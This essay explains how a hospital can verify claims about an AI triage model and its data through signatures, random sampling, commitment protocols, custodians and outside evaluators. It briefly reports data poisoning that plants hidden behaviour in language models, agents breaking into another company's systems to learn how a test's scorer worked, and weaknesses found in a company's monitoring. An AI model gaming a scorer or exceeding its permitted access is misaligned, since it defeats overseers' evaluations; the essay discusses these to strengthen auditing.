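A signature on a single record can't show that the whole set is representative or complete, but a source can also sign a statement about the set, such as "these are all emergency visits to our three sites in 2025". In ZKPROV, the package that the authority signs has room for such a description, and the vendor could prove that its data match the root in the same package. The buyer would then have a claim from the source that the vendor can't alter, but would still have to judge whether the source knew what it was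 signing and had any reason to lie.

| Attestation | Genuine | Representative | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institution signs each record | Yes, if the institution is honest and careful | No, the vendor can choose among signed records | No, the vendor can leave signed records out |
| An institution signs the root of a whole dataset | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the institution chose the records well | The vendor can't drop records, but the institution can |
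| A data owner's posted commitment, with a membership check for each record | Yes, if the owner is honest and both commitments hold the same table | No | No, the vendor can use only part of the owner's set |
| Each person signs their own record | Shows that a registered person agreed to it, if the registry is honest | No, people who can't or won't sign are missing | No |
| A device signs at capture | Shows which device recorded the data, but not what was in front of it | No | No |
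| A trusted execution environment signs a report on the program | Only if the program fetches the data from a sound source | Only if the program draws a fair sample from the right population | Only if the program can see everything that belongs in the data |
| Network taps, with random checks | No | No | Can expose training on undeclared data, but not records left out |

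## How much can random sampling establish?

When data is signed, the hospital still has to trust whoever signed it. It can rely less on other people's word by examining a random sample itself. Records sampled from the vendor's committed dataset help it judge whether that dataset is genuine, while patients sampled from its own emergency department show how well the model works there.

### Spot-checking committed records

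Suppose the vendor has committed to its 200,000 training visits with a Merkle tree. The hospital picks positions at random, the vendor opens the records at those positions, and the source hospitals look up each visit in their own files. If a share f of the records is false, a single draw misses them with probability 1 − f. At least one of n independent draws therefore finds a false record with probability

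1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 draws work as well for 200 million visits as for 200,000, as long as 1% of them are false.

| Share of false records | False records among 200,000 | Draws for 95% detection | Draws for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

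The hospital has to choose the positions after the vendor commits. Otherwise the vendor could put real visits at the chosen positions and invented ones everywhere else. The hospital also has to count a refusal to open a record as a false record. If it excuses refusals, for instance when the patient has withdrawn consent, the vendor can refuse whenever the record is false.

The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false record and never rejects a true one. If staff at the source hospitals overlook half of the false records, the hospital needs about twice as many draws. False alarms increase the number of draws even more. Suppose 2% of an honest vendor's records disagree with the source because of typing errors. The hospital can no longer reject the dataset over a single mismatch and has to distinguish a rate of 2% from, say, 3%. With a 5% chance of error in either direction, that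 takes about 2,600 draws instead of 300.

Even if a random sample contains no false records, the full dataset may contain a few, and a few can do harm. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the language models they tested, whatever the model's size. If a training set of 100 million documents contained 250 malicious ones (0.00025%), an auditor would have to sample about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them, and would then have to recognise it as malicious.

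The hospital can sample more effectively if it knows where false records would matter most. The vendor that was short of children with sepsis wrote 400 such records itself. These are only 0.2% of 200,000 visits, so 300 draws have a 45% chance of including one. But if the dataset contains 1,000 records of children with sepsis, 40% of that group is invented, and ten draws from it have an over 99% chance of including an invented record. If the vendor uses an audit function to prove which positions hold these children's records, it can't leave the suspicious ones off the list.

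### Fresh cases for a committed model

An audit set can pass every spot check and still consist of easy cases. The remedy is a fresh sample of the hospital's own patients, drawn after the vendor has committed to the model. Luck and colleagues turn this into a protocol that they call commit-sample-prove:

1. The vendor commits to the model and sends the commitment to the hospital.
2. The hospital draws n cases independently from its patient population and sends them to the vendor with the correct labels.
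3. The vendor proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on these cases is no higher than an agreed cut-off.
4. The hospital accepts the model if the proof verifies.

The protocol is about as reliable as the statistical test inside it, according to the paper's main theorem. Suppose a good model fails the test on a fresh sample with probability at most a, and a bad model passes with probability at most b. Then an honest vendor with a good model fails the audit with probability at most a. A dishonest vendor gets a bad model accepted with probability at most about b, whatever it tries.

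For accuracy, both probabilities follow from a standard bound. The error rate on n independent cases differs from the model's true error rate by more than d with probability at most

2 × exp(−2nd²).

With n = 10,000 and d = 0.02, this is 2 × e^(−8), or about 0.0007. Suppose the hospital will accept an error rate of t = 6%, the rate that the vendor claims. It sets the cut-off at t + d, or 8%, so that an honest vendor almost never fails because of an unlucky draw. A model that passes then has a true error rate of at most t + 2d, or 10%, unless an event with a probability below 0.001 has occurred. To be equally sure that the true error rate is at most 6%, the hospital has to set the cut-off at 4%, and the vendor needs a model with a true error rate of about 2% to be confident of passing.

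The bound holds for every possible error rate, including 50%, where chance has the largest effect, so at low error rates it requires more cases than necessary. For 2,000 cases it gives a failure probability of 40%, which is too high to be useful. A direct calculation shows that a model with a true error rate of 10% would fall below the 8% cut-off in only about one in 800 audits of that size. The hospital could therefore use 2,000 cases, as many as the vendor's own audit set contained, if it draws them itself.

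The result is much less precise for small groups. If 5% of the 10,000 patients are children, the sample contains about 500 of them. For the same failure probability, d rises from 2 percentage points to 9. A hospital that needs a more precise result for children has to sample more of them.

The 0.0007 is the chance that a particular bad model passes. If the vendor could submit 1,000 different bad models, each tested on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 49%. The hospital should therefore limit the number of attempts and record them.

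### Why the order matters

Any particular bad model looks good on fewer than one in a thousand of the sets of 10,000 patients that the hospital might draw. If the vendor commits to a bad model before the draw, the hospital will almost certainly draw a set on which it doesn't look good. But a vendor that sees the set before committing can choose a bad model that looks good on that set, such as one that stores the answers. The bound doesn't apply to a model chosen this way, however large n is.

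A practical commitment is binding only because opening it in two ways would take too much computation, so the theorem's proof must rule out a vendor that keeps two models ready and picks one after seeing the cases. Luck and colleagues imagine returning the vendor to the moment after its commitment and giving it new cases. If it answers with the same model, that model has to pass another independent test. If it answers with a different model, it has opened one commitment in two ways, which is infeasible.

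The third step can use an existing zero-knowledge proof system. Luck and colleagues note that their protocol can use the decision-tree scheme by Jiaheng Zhang and others, which is vulnerable when the audit set is public but gives a guarantee about the whole population when used within the protocol. Proving time grows with the number of cases, so 10,000 cases take about five times as long as the 2,000 in the vendor's own audit set.

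As Luck and colleagues acknowledge, the protocol doesn't yet cover differential privacy, because there is no practical set of test cases the hospital could draw to check it.

### Using the same cases again

After the audit, the vendor knows all 10,000 cases and their labels. It can train its next version on them, which would make that version's score on the same set worthless. According to Luck and colleagues, the auditor can avoid this by continually collecting fresh data, hiding the cases during the audit with secure multi-party computation, or continuing to audit the model on real users' data after deployment. All three take more work than reusing the same cases. Keeping the cases secret also requires deciding who holds them.

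Reuse is safe when everything under test was fixed before the draw. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, calculate how many cases a shared audit set needs to answer k questions about a model. The model and the questions have to be settled in advance. To measure every rate to within g/4, with a total failure probability of δ, it is enough to draw

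8 × ln(2k/δ) / g²

cases. For g = 4 percentage points and δ = 0.001, one question takes about 38,000 cases and twenty questions take about 53,000. The nineteen extra questions add only 39% because k appears inside a logarithm.

The same calculation covers twenty versions of a model if the vendor commits to all of them before the hospital draws the cases. The hospital can then compare their scores on one set of cases, and luck hardly inflates the best score, because all twenty scores are close to their true values at once. The hospital takes a risk if it tests one version, shows the vendor the cases and then accepts a new version.

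### Letting the vendor do most of the work

Fresh cases are expensive because somebody has to collect them and somebody has to judge the model's answers. If the triage model writes recommendations, a doctor has to read each one. The vendor has more money and a stronger interest in a good result, so the hospital might let the vendor's doctors mark the answers and then check only some of the marks itself.

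Couteau and colleagues analyse this division of labour. Suppose the vendor claims that 94% of the model's recommendations are right. The hospital is willing to accept the claim if it is off by 1 percentage point or less, and wants to catch it if it is off by more than 5. The difference between these two tolerances is the gap g, here 4 points. A simple protocol then works as follows:

1. The hospital draws m fresh cases and sends them to the vendor.
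2. The vendor runs the model on all of them, has its doctors mark every answer as right or wrong, and returns the marks.
3. The hospital rejects the claim if the share marked right differs from 94% by more than 3 points.
4. The hospital picks some of the m cases at random and has its own doctors mark them. It rejects the claim if any mark differs from the vendor's.

If the true rate is more than 5 points away from 94%, the vendor has to falsify marks to pass the third step. If m is large enough, the correct marks would give a share within 1 point of the true rate, so more than 1% of the marks must be false. The formula for spot checks then applies, and 459 checks find a false mark with 99% probability.

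With the constants that Couteau and colleagues use, and an error probability of at most 2% in either direction, the numbers are:

| Gap g | Fresh cases the hospital draws | Cases the hospital's doctors mark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 26,492 | 459 |
| 2 points | 105,967 | 919 |
| 1 point | 423,866 | 1,840 |

Halving the gap g doubles the marking for the hospital's doctors but quadruples the number of cases the hospital has to draw, so marking grows in proportion to 1/g and sampling in proportion to 1/g². Couteau and colleagues also give a version in which the vendor sends totals instead of every mark, which reduces communication but not the number of samples.

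They prove that any protocol needs at least on the order of 1/g² sampled cases, unless the rates in question are close to 0 or 100%. Imagine one population in which the model is right 93% of the time and another in which it is right 85% of the time. In the second, a dishonest vendor can give exactly the answers that an honest vendor would give in the first. The hospital can then tell which population it is dealing with only from its own cases, however many rounds of questions it asks. The number of cases it needs grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates.

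This result describes how fast the number of fresh cases needed grows, but it only loosely constrains the number itself. For the 4-point gap above, the lower bound rules out only protocols with fewer than 26 fresh cases, while the protocol uses 26,492. A careful statistician could probably use far fewer.

Rates close to zero are the exception because one counterexample refutes a claim of "never". Suppose the vendor claims that its model never labels a heart attack "not urgent". If the hospital draws 300 fresh heart attack cases and the model gets all of them right, the hospital can rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The number of cases needed to test such a claim is proportional to 1/g, so hospitals should ask for claims of this kind where the medicine allows it.

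The protocol with 459 checks also assumes that the two sides' doctors always agree, which they won't in borderline cases. Couteau and colleagues have a second protocol that tolerates some disagreement. For right-or-wrong marks, it works if the gap is more than twice the share of cases on which the doctors disagree. If they disagree on 1% of cases, a gap of 4 points shrinks to an effective gap of 2, and the hospital needs about four times as many samples. If they disagree on 2%, the effective gap is zero and the protocol doesn't work. Doctors judging triage recommendations may well disagree more often than that, so the hospital would have to accept a much wider gap or write much stricter marking rules.

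Artificial patients would reduce the work of sampling. If both sides use the same public program to generate them, a lottery draw held after the vendor has committed can serve as the random seed. The vendor then tests the model on the full set once, and each hospital generates and marks only the cases it wants to check. Each hospital's work then grows only in proportion to 1/g. However, the certificate describes the model's performance only on artificial patients.

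### Is 94% any good?

Even a precise estimate doesn't tell the hospital whether it could get a better model elsewhere. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who wants $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy. The model is close to the best available if no model of its type can exceed 81%, but the buyer should refuse if others reach 95%.

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff proposed a definition for this situation in 2021. Take a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and let opt be the lowest error rate that any of them achieves on the population. A protocol verifies learning for this class if it meets two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

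- With an honest seller, the buyer ends up with a model whose error rate is at most opt + ε.
- With a dishonest seller, the buyer either gets such a model or rejects the offer.

If the buyer knows that the class contains a perfect model, opt is zero and a fresh sample is enough to check the seller's model. Otherwise the buyer has to learn something about opt without searching through all the models, because a buyer who could search them all wouldn't need the seller.

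The saving depends on how flexible the class is. Theorists measure this by the VC dimension v, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. The number of samples needed to learn a good model grows in proportion to v. Shafer reports that for some classes, the number a buyer needs to verify a good model grows only in proportion to √v. If v rises by a factor of 100, learning then takes 100 times as many samples, but verification takes only 10 times as many. Mutreja and Shafer proved in 2023 that a buyer can't do better than √v for any class.

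In the protocol behind the positive result, the seller divides the cases into k types and states how common each type is. The buyer checks this description of the population using its own samples. The number of samples needed grows with √k.

### Comparing whole populations

The same kind of check can help test whether a dataset is representative. Suppose the hospital sorts triage records by age, pulse and temperature, with 20 bands for each, and by 125 types of complaint. This gives k = 20 × 20 × 20 × 125 = 1,000,000 types of patient. How many records would the hospital need to check a claim about how common these types are?

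Theorists usually start with the claim that all k types are equally common. This isn't true of patients in a real emergency department, but the case shows where √k comes from. If a million types are equally common, two patients of the same type start to appear in a sample after about √k = 1,000 draws. If some types are more common than others, repeats tend to come sooner. With far fewer draws, the hospital sees hardly any repeats in either case, so it has no evidence for testing the claim.

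Chiesa and Gur showed in 2018 that an untrusted prover can't reduce this number by more than a constant factor. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument. The honest prover's answers depend only on the claim that all types are equally common, so the verifier can compute them alone. Any protocol with a prover can therefore be turned into a test without one, which is known to need on the order of √k samples.

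A prover can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for other properties. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) summarises results by Herman and Rothblum on quantities such as the number of types that occur, or the entropy, which measures how evenly the records are spread over the types. Without a prover, estimating these quantities takes a number of samples nearly proportional to k. A verifier checking a value claimed by an untrusted prover needs only about √k. For a million types, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the number of samples from a million to a thousand.

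The hospital could use this to detect a vendor that made 200,000 visits by copying a few thousand real ones, because the dataset would contain too few types. But these quantities don't depend on which types are common. If every 80-year-old in the data became a 20-year-old and vice versa, the entropy would stay the same.

To find out whether the vendor's patients resemble its own, the hospital has to compare two unknown populations type by type. Canonne and colleagues report that with k types, this takes on the order of k^(2/3) samples without a prover (10,000 for a million types) and still at least on the order of √k with one. The hospital can reduce k by using broader types. With five age bands, two levels of urgency and ten groups of complaints, k is 100 and √k is 10. But the hospital would then miss any difference within a type, for example if all the vendor's patients aged 60 to 80 were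 close to 60.

### Proving a difference is cheaper

Canonne and colleagues discovered that the opposite claim is much easier to verify. Their verifier is a buyer of data, and the seller wants to prove that the dataset differs clearly from random noise. In each round:

1. The buyer secretly tosses a coin. On heads, it draws a record from the seller's data. On tails, it makes up a record by choosing one of the k types at random.
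2. It sends the record to the seller without revealing the result of the toss.
3. The seller guesses where the record came from.

If the data are just noise, the seller can only guess and is right half the time. In general, the best possible guesser is right with probability

1/2 + D/2,

where D is the distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no type in common. For D = 0.8 the seller can be right 90% of the time, and for D = 0.1 at most 55%. Suppose the buyer plays 40 rounds and accepts if the seller is right at least 30 times. The chance of a wrong decision is then below 1% in both cases. The number of rounds doesn't depend on k, so 40 records are enough for a hundred types or for a billion.

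The two directions differ so much because a seller can demonstrate an ability but not the lack of one. A seller who keeps guessing correctly must be able to tell the two sources apart, but one who guesses badly may be doing so on purpose. The hospital needs evidence of representativeness, which is a claim that two populations are alike, so the seller can't prove it by winning this game.

Canonne and colleagues also object that earlier protocols require a buyer to have √k samples from the dataset it hopes to buy. The hospital is better off in one respect, because the population it cares about is its own patients, whose records it has. But several protocols above require it to send some of those records to the vendor, which it doesn't trust.

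Herman and Rothblum's saving relies on messages that the verifier computes from its sample and from secret random choices. Du and colleagues prove that these secret choices bring no advantage when strict differential privacy protects the sample, at least in protocols with one message in each direction. For a sample of 10,000 patients, "strict" means a privacy parameter of around 0.01 or less. The best known protocol without secret choices needs about k^(2/3) samples for k types, so for a million types, privacy may increase the number of samples needed from 1,000 to 10,000.

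### Who is on the list?

All these results assume that the hospital can draw independent cases from the population it wants to know about. The hospital wants to know about next year's patients, but it can't sample them yet, so it draws from a list instead, such as last year's emergency visits with a complete record. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame.

The frame leaves people out. Some patients went home before a doctor saw them, and for others nobody recorded whether they had really needed urgent care. Suppose the frame covers 90% of the population and the model's error rate within it is 6%. For the remaining 10%, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall error rate therefore lies between

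0.9 × 6% = 5.4% and 0.9 × 6% + 10% = 15.4%.

With 10,000 cases from the frame, the hospital can estimate the 6% to within 2 points, and with a million cases, to within 0.2 points. The other range stays 10 points wide with either sample, because neither can include anyone from the missing group.

Couteau and colleagues give a general version of this calculation for artificial patients, and the same mathematics applies to an imperfect frame. Let τ be the distance between the distribution that the hospital samples and the real one, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as D above. An overall error rate can then differ between the two by at most τ. For a group that makes up a share β of the sampled cases, the difference can be as large as

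2τ / (β − τ).

Suppose τ is 2%. If patients over 65 make up 30% of the cases, the error rate for that group could be off by 14 points. If children make up 5%, the formula gives 133 points, so a certificate about children would guarantee nothing. The protocols don't measure τ, so the hospital needs separate evidence for it.

The sampled cases may also not be independent. Suppose 10,000 visits come from 1,000 chronically ill patients with ten visits each, and the model is either right on all of a patient's visits or wrong on all of them. The sample then provides only as much information as 1,000 independent cases, and the bound for d = 0.02 rises from 0.0007 to 0.9. The hospital can draw one visit per patient instead, but frequent visitors then count for less than their share of its visits.

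The hospital can avoid some of these problems by sampling patients as they arrive. After the vendor has committed, the model would run in the background without influencing treatment, and doctors would later establish who had needed urgent care. The sample would then include people who leave early, if somebody calls them afterwards. In a department with 100 visits a day, collecting 2,000 cases takes only 20 days, but a sample taken in July would miss winter flu. Picking one patient in five at random would spread the same number of cases over 100 days and cover more of the year.

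## What does independent custody of data add?

A hospital that has collected 2,000 fresh cases must store them until the vendor commits to its model. If the vendor gets a copy before then, it can fit the model to the cases, and neither a signature on the cases nor the way the hospital sampled them will reveal this. A custodian is a party independent of the vendor that holds data and controls who sees them and when. Here, it keeps the cases from the vendor until the vendor has committed to its model.

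The hospital can be its own custodian. A separate custodian makes more sense when many hospitals buy from the same few vendors, because one audit set can then serve all of them.

### The custody protocol

With a custodian, an audit of the triage model goes through five steps:

1. The custodian collects the cases, has doctors label them, and publishes a dated commitment c_A. It also announces the pass mark and fixes the program that will grade the answers.
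2. The vendor publishes c_W, the commitment to its weights. It commits to any system prompt and random seed at the same time.
3. The custodian releases the cases for the test, and the model answers them.
4. The vendor proves that the model behind c_W got the stated score on the cases behind c_A. The custodian and any interested hospital check the proof.
5. The custodian retires the set and opens c_A, so that anyone with permission to read the records can check the cases and labels. If nobody outside has seen the cases, it can instead keep them for another round.

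The first step protects the vendor, because without c_A a custodian that favoured a competitor could wait for the vendor's answers and then swap in harder cases. The second step protects the hospitals in the same way.

In the commit-sample-prove protocol, the hospital draws the cases only after the vendor has committed, so there is nothing to leak beforehand. Here the cases may sit in a custodian's files for months. Suppose a share q of them leaks and the model memorises those cases. A model with a true accuracy of a then scores

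a + q × (1 − a).

If a = 80%, leaking one case in ten adds 2 percentage points. The vendor would need 70% of the cases to reach 94%.

The custodian has to guard the grading program too. OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

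### Who runs the model?

In the third step, somebody has to bring the cases and the weights together. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, it can read every case. The protocols by Luck and colleagues and by Couteau and colleagues work this way, the latter with real patients. This doesn't compromise the test in progress, because c_W already fixes the model. But the custodian can't reuse the cases to test the vendor's next version, and the vendor now holds the records of patients who never dealt with it.

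The vendor could instead give its weights to the custodian, which would run the test on a computer without a network connection. Hospitals that trust the custodian wouldn't need a zero-knowledge proof of the score, because the custodian can check the weights against c_W and calculate the score itself. But the vendor has to trust the custodian with its product. A vendor of a small triage model might accept this under a strict contract, but the developer of a leading language model would be risking its most valuable asset.

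A trusted execution environment can receive both the weights and the cases in encrypted form, subject to the hardware weaknesses described earlier. Secure multi-party computation does not need this hardware. The custodian splits every number in a case into two random-looking parts that add up to it. For a pulse of 118, it might keep 5,031 and send the vendor −4,913. The vendor splits its weights in the same way. To add two hidden numbers, each side adds its own parts. To multiply them, the two sides have to exchange messages, and a large language model needs billions of multiplications for every word. The protocol must also check that the vendor's parts belong to the weights behind c_W, or the vendor could enter a different model.

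The remaining option is to let the vendor see the cases and then retire them. This is simple, but somebody has to label a new set each time. If a doctor needs ten minutes per case, 2,000 cases take 333 hours, and separate sets for ten vendors would keep one doctor busy for about two years. The custodian can avoid most of this work by having all ten vendors commit by the same date and then testing them all on the same set.

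| Who runs the test | Who sees the cases, besides the custodian | Who sees the weights, besides the vendor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, once per set | The vendor | Nobody | The custodian needs new cases for every round |
| The custodian | Nobody | The custodian | The vendor has to trust the custodian with its product |
| A neutral enclave | Nobody | Nobody | Both sides have to trust the chip and whoever houses it |
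| Both sides, by secure computation | Nobody | Nobody | Slow for large models |

The vendor learns its score under all four arrangements, so the custodian has to limit the number of attempts even when the cases stay secret.

### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, uses several of these arrangements for its ARC-AGI tests, which measure whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, describes three sets of tasks. Anyone can download the Public tasks. The foundation tests commercial models on the Semi-Private set, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers. Only a few trusted parties have access to the Private set, which the foundation uses for its competition.

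For the Semi-Private set, the foundation requires every company to agree not to retain the data. It acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, and it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. A custodian can't see whether a company has deleted its logs, so replacing the test each year is probably the stronger protection.

When the foundation verifies an outside team's open-source entry, it runs the program itself. Staff first check that the code doesn't log sensitive information or contact unknown services, then swap in the hidden tasks. The competition also limited the Private set to a single use. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025*, the live leaderboard showed scores on the Semi-Private set, and the foundation reported Private set results only after the contest had closed. Teams had to publish their solutions before they received these final scores, a condition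 that the triage vendor would refuse.

The foundation also watches the gap between a model's scores on Public and Semi-Private tasks and treats a shrinking gap as a possible sign that the Semi-Private tasks have leaked. This is weak evidence. In ARC-AGI-1, where the Public tasks are easier, suppose the Public score rises from 90% to 98% and the Semi-Private score from 80% to 96%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, but the newer model may just be better. In ARC-AGI-3 the Semi-Private tasks are easier, so a leak would widen the gap.

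### FrontierMath and its holdout

Epoch AI is the custodian of the FrontierMath benchmark but doesn't fully control it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and has access to the statements and solutions of all but 50 of them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on these problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

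Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved. OpenAI's access to the problems became public in January 2025. In an online discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a reply on Epoch AI's behalf said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. OpenAI staff denied using the problems to develop o3. That may well be true, but readers of o3's score had to take the company's word for it. A commitment to the weights wouldn't have settled the matter, because OpenAI could read the problems before the model was final.

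At that point, Epoch AI was still finalising the 50 held-out problems. OpenAI was to receive their statements but not their solutions. Withholding solutions protects a test more when the answers are hard to find. An expert may need days to solve a research-level mathematics problem, but a vendor that receives unlabelled triage cases can have its own doctors label them in an afternoon or two.

Fifty problems are also too few to detect a small benefit reliably. If a model solves about half of all the problems, its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 can differ by 15 percentage points by chance alone. Only a larger difference would be good evidence that the model had benefited from seeing the solutions.

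### A reference known to be real

Arms-control inspectors face a similar problem with physical objects. Under a disarmament treaty, a country might present warheads for destruction, and inspectors would have to confirm that they are real without learning how they work. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston propose comparing each item with a reference warhead.

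A neutron beam passes through the item and reaches a grid of detectors. Before the test, the country secretly loads each detector with the count that a real warhead would bring up to an agreed total. If that total is 5,000 and a real warhead lets 1,800 neutrons through to one detector, the country loads that detector with 3,200. A real warhead then brings every detector to about 5,000, so the inspectors see a flat image and learn nothing about the design. A dummy that lets 2,500 neutrons through to that detector brings it to 5,700.

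The country might load the detectors to suit a dummy, so it must prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which goes behind the reference and which behind the item. Detectors loaded for a dummy show the wrong total if placed behind the reference. Each round therefore has at least a one-half probability of exposing the cheating, and five rounds have a probability of about 97%.

This shows only that the item matches the reference. If the reference is a dummy, any similar dummy will pass, just as invented patient records satisfy the training statement.

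To obtain a real warhead, inspectors could arrive unannounced at a base and pick one at random from a missile on duty. A country that relies on its missiles for defence has a strong reason to keep real warheads on them. Even if 10% were dummies, the chance that five random picks were all dummies would be 1 in 100,000. If the five included both dummies and real warheads, comparing them with one another would reveal the mixture.

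Afterwards, neither side can keep the reference alone. The country could replace it with a dummy, and the inspectors could take it apart and learn the design. The two sides would have to store it together, behind locks from both sides, with cameras and seals that nobody can open without visible damage. They would also have to watch it while it is moved from the missile to storage, because an unobserved hour would be enough for a swap. Each type of warhead needs its own reference.

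The medical counterpart of a missile on duty is a record that doctors are using to treat someone. A hospital has little reason to falsify a pulse on the day of the visit, since the error could harm the patient. A custodian that copies randomly chosen records that day therefore gets better evidence than one that asks for a dataset once a sale is expected. Patients differ much more than warheads of the same type, which are nearly identical, so the custodian can only compare a vendor's records with its copies as populations or look up the same visit in both.

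### Custody of training data and prompts

A source hospital can keep its records, rather than just signing them and handing them over, and let the vendor send its training program to the hospital's computers. The vendor then has no copy to which it could add invented patients, and the hospital can publish c_D itself. This adds work for the hospital, which has to inspect the program and make sure the finished weights don't contain memorised details about patients. If the vendor needs records from 20 hospitals, the hospitals also have to agree on who runs the training.

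An archive can act as custodian for text from the web. Suppose a developer claims that it trained on a medical society's guidelines as they stood in March 2024. Even if the society has since changed its website, an archive that saved the page that month can confirm the old wording, though not that the guidelines gave good advice.

Prompts need a custodian between the users and the model. The vendor in the earlier example showed the hospital 500 questions that the vendor said came from nurses. If the nurses' questions pass through a gateway that the hospital controls, the gateway can store each question before forwarding it and publish a commitment to the stored questions every night. The hospital can later draw 500 of them at random, and the vendor's marketing department cannot add its own.

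A gateway can also mix audit cases into ordinary traffic. If the vendor receives 300 questions a day and ten of them are audit cases, it doesn't know which ten to treat with special care. This is useful when the vendor offers no proof of which model answered. But the gateway's store contains whatever nurses have typed about their patients, so the hospital should encrypt it and delete it after a fixed period.

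### Outside evaluators and the company's own records

Some evidence, such as records of how a model behaved during training, exists only inside the company that develops the model. The company keeps custody of that evidence, and outsiders have to negotiate for access. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

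The two companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about who would control publication. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that there are no uniform rules and that the balance of power is lopsided.

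On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of the three access tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

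Redactions mattered in an earlier project, separate from the embedded programme. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

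Both points are reasonable, and readers are left with METR's attestation. METR could strengthen it by publishing a commitment to the full report along with the redacted version. A court or regulator that obtained the full text in 2028 could then confirm that nobody had changed it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's team will spend four months inside the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may interview. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose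 the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A company that picks the interviewees has the same power as a vendor that picks its own audit cases. Their answers may all be true and still give a misleading picture. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

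Outside researchers can find problems even with limited access. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system within three weeks. But time can be as scarce as access. After the July break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

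### When the custodian fails

A custodian needs money, and the companies under test often have the most to give. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, accepts donations from AI companies. It names all its donors, gives them no privileged access to hidden tasks, and requires staff with a personal interest in a company to stay out of decisions about that company's results. An academic panel reviews the policy but not every result.

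Accenture, a consulting firm, has closer ties to Anthropic. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may not need Anthropic's fees to survive, but it could lose a partner if its report is harsh.

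An evaluator that takes no fees can also depend on the companies it evaluates. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies affected the project. For example, METR set a relatively high bar for which redactions to contest and let companies leave the project without public notice. A funding rule wouldn't have prevented this, because METR needed access from the companies.

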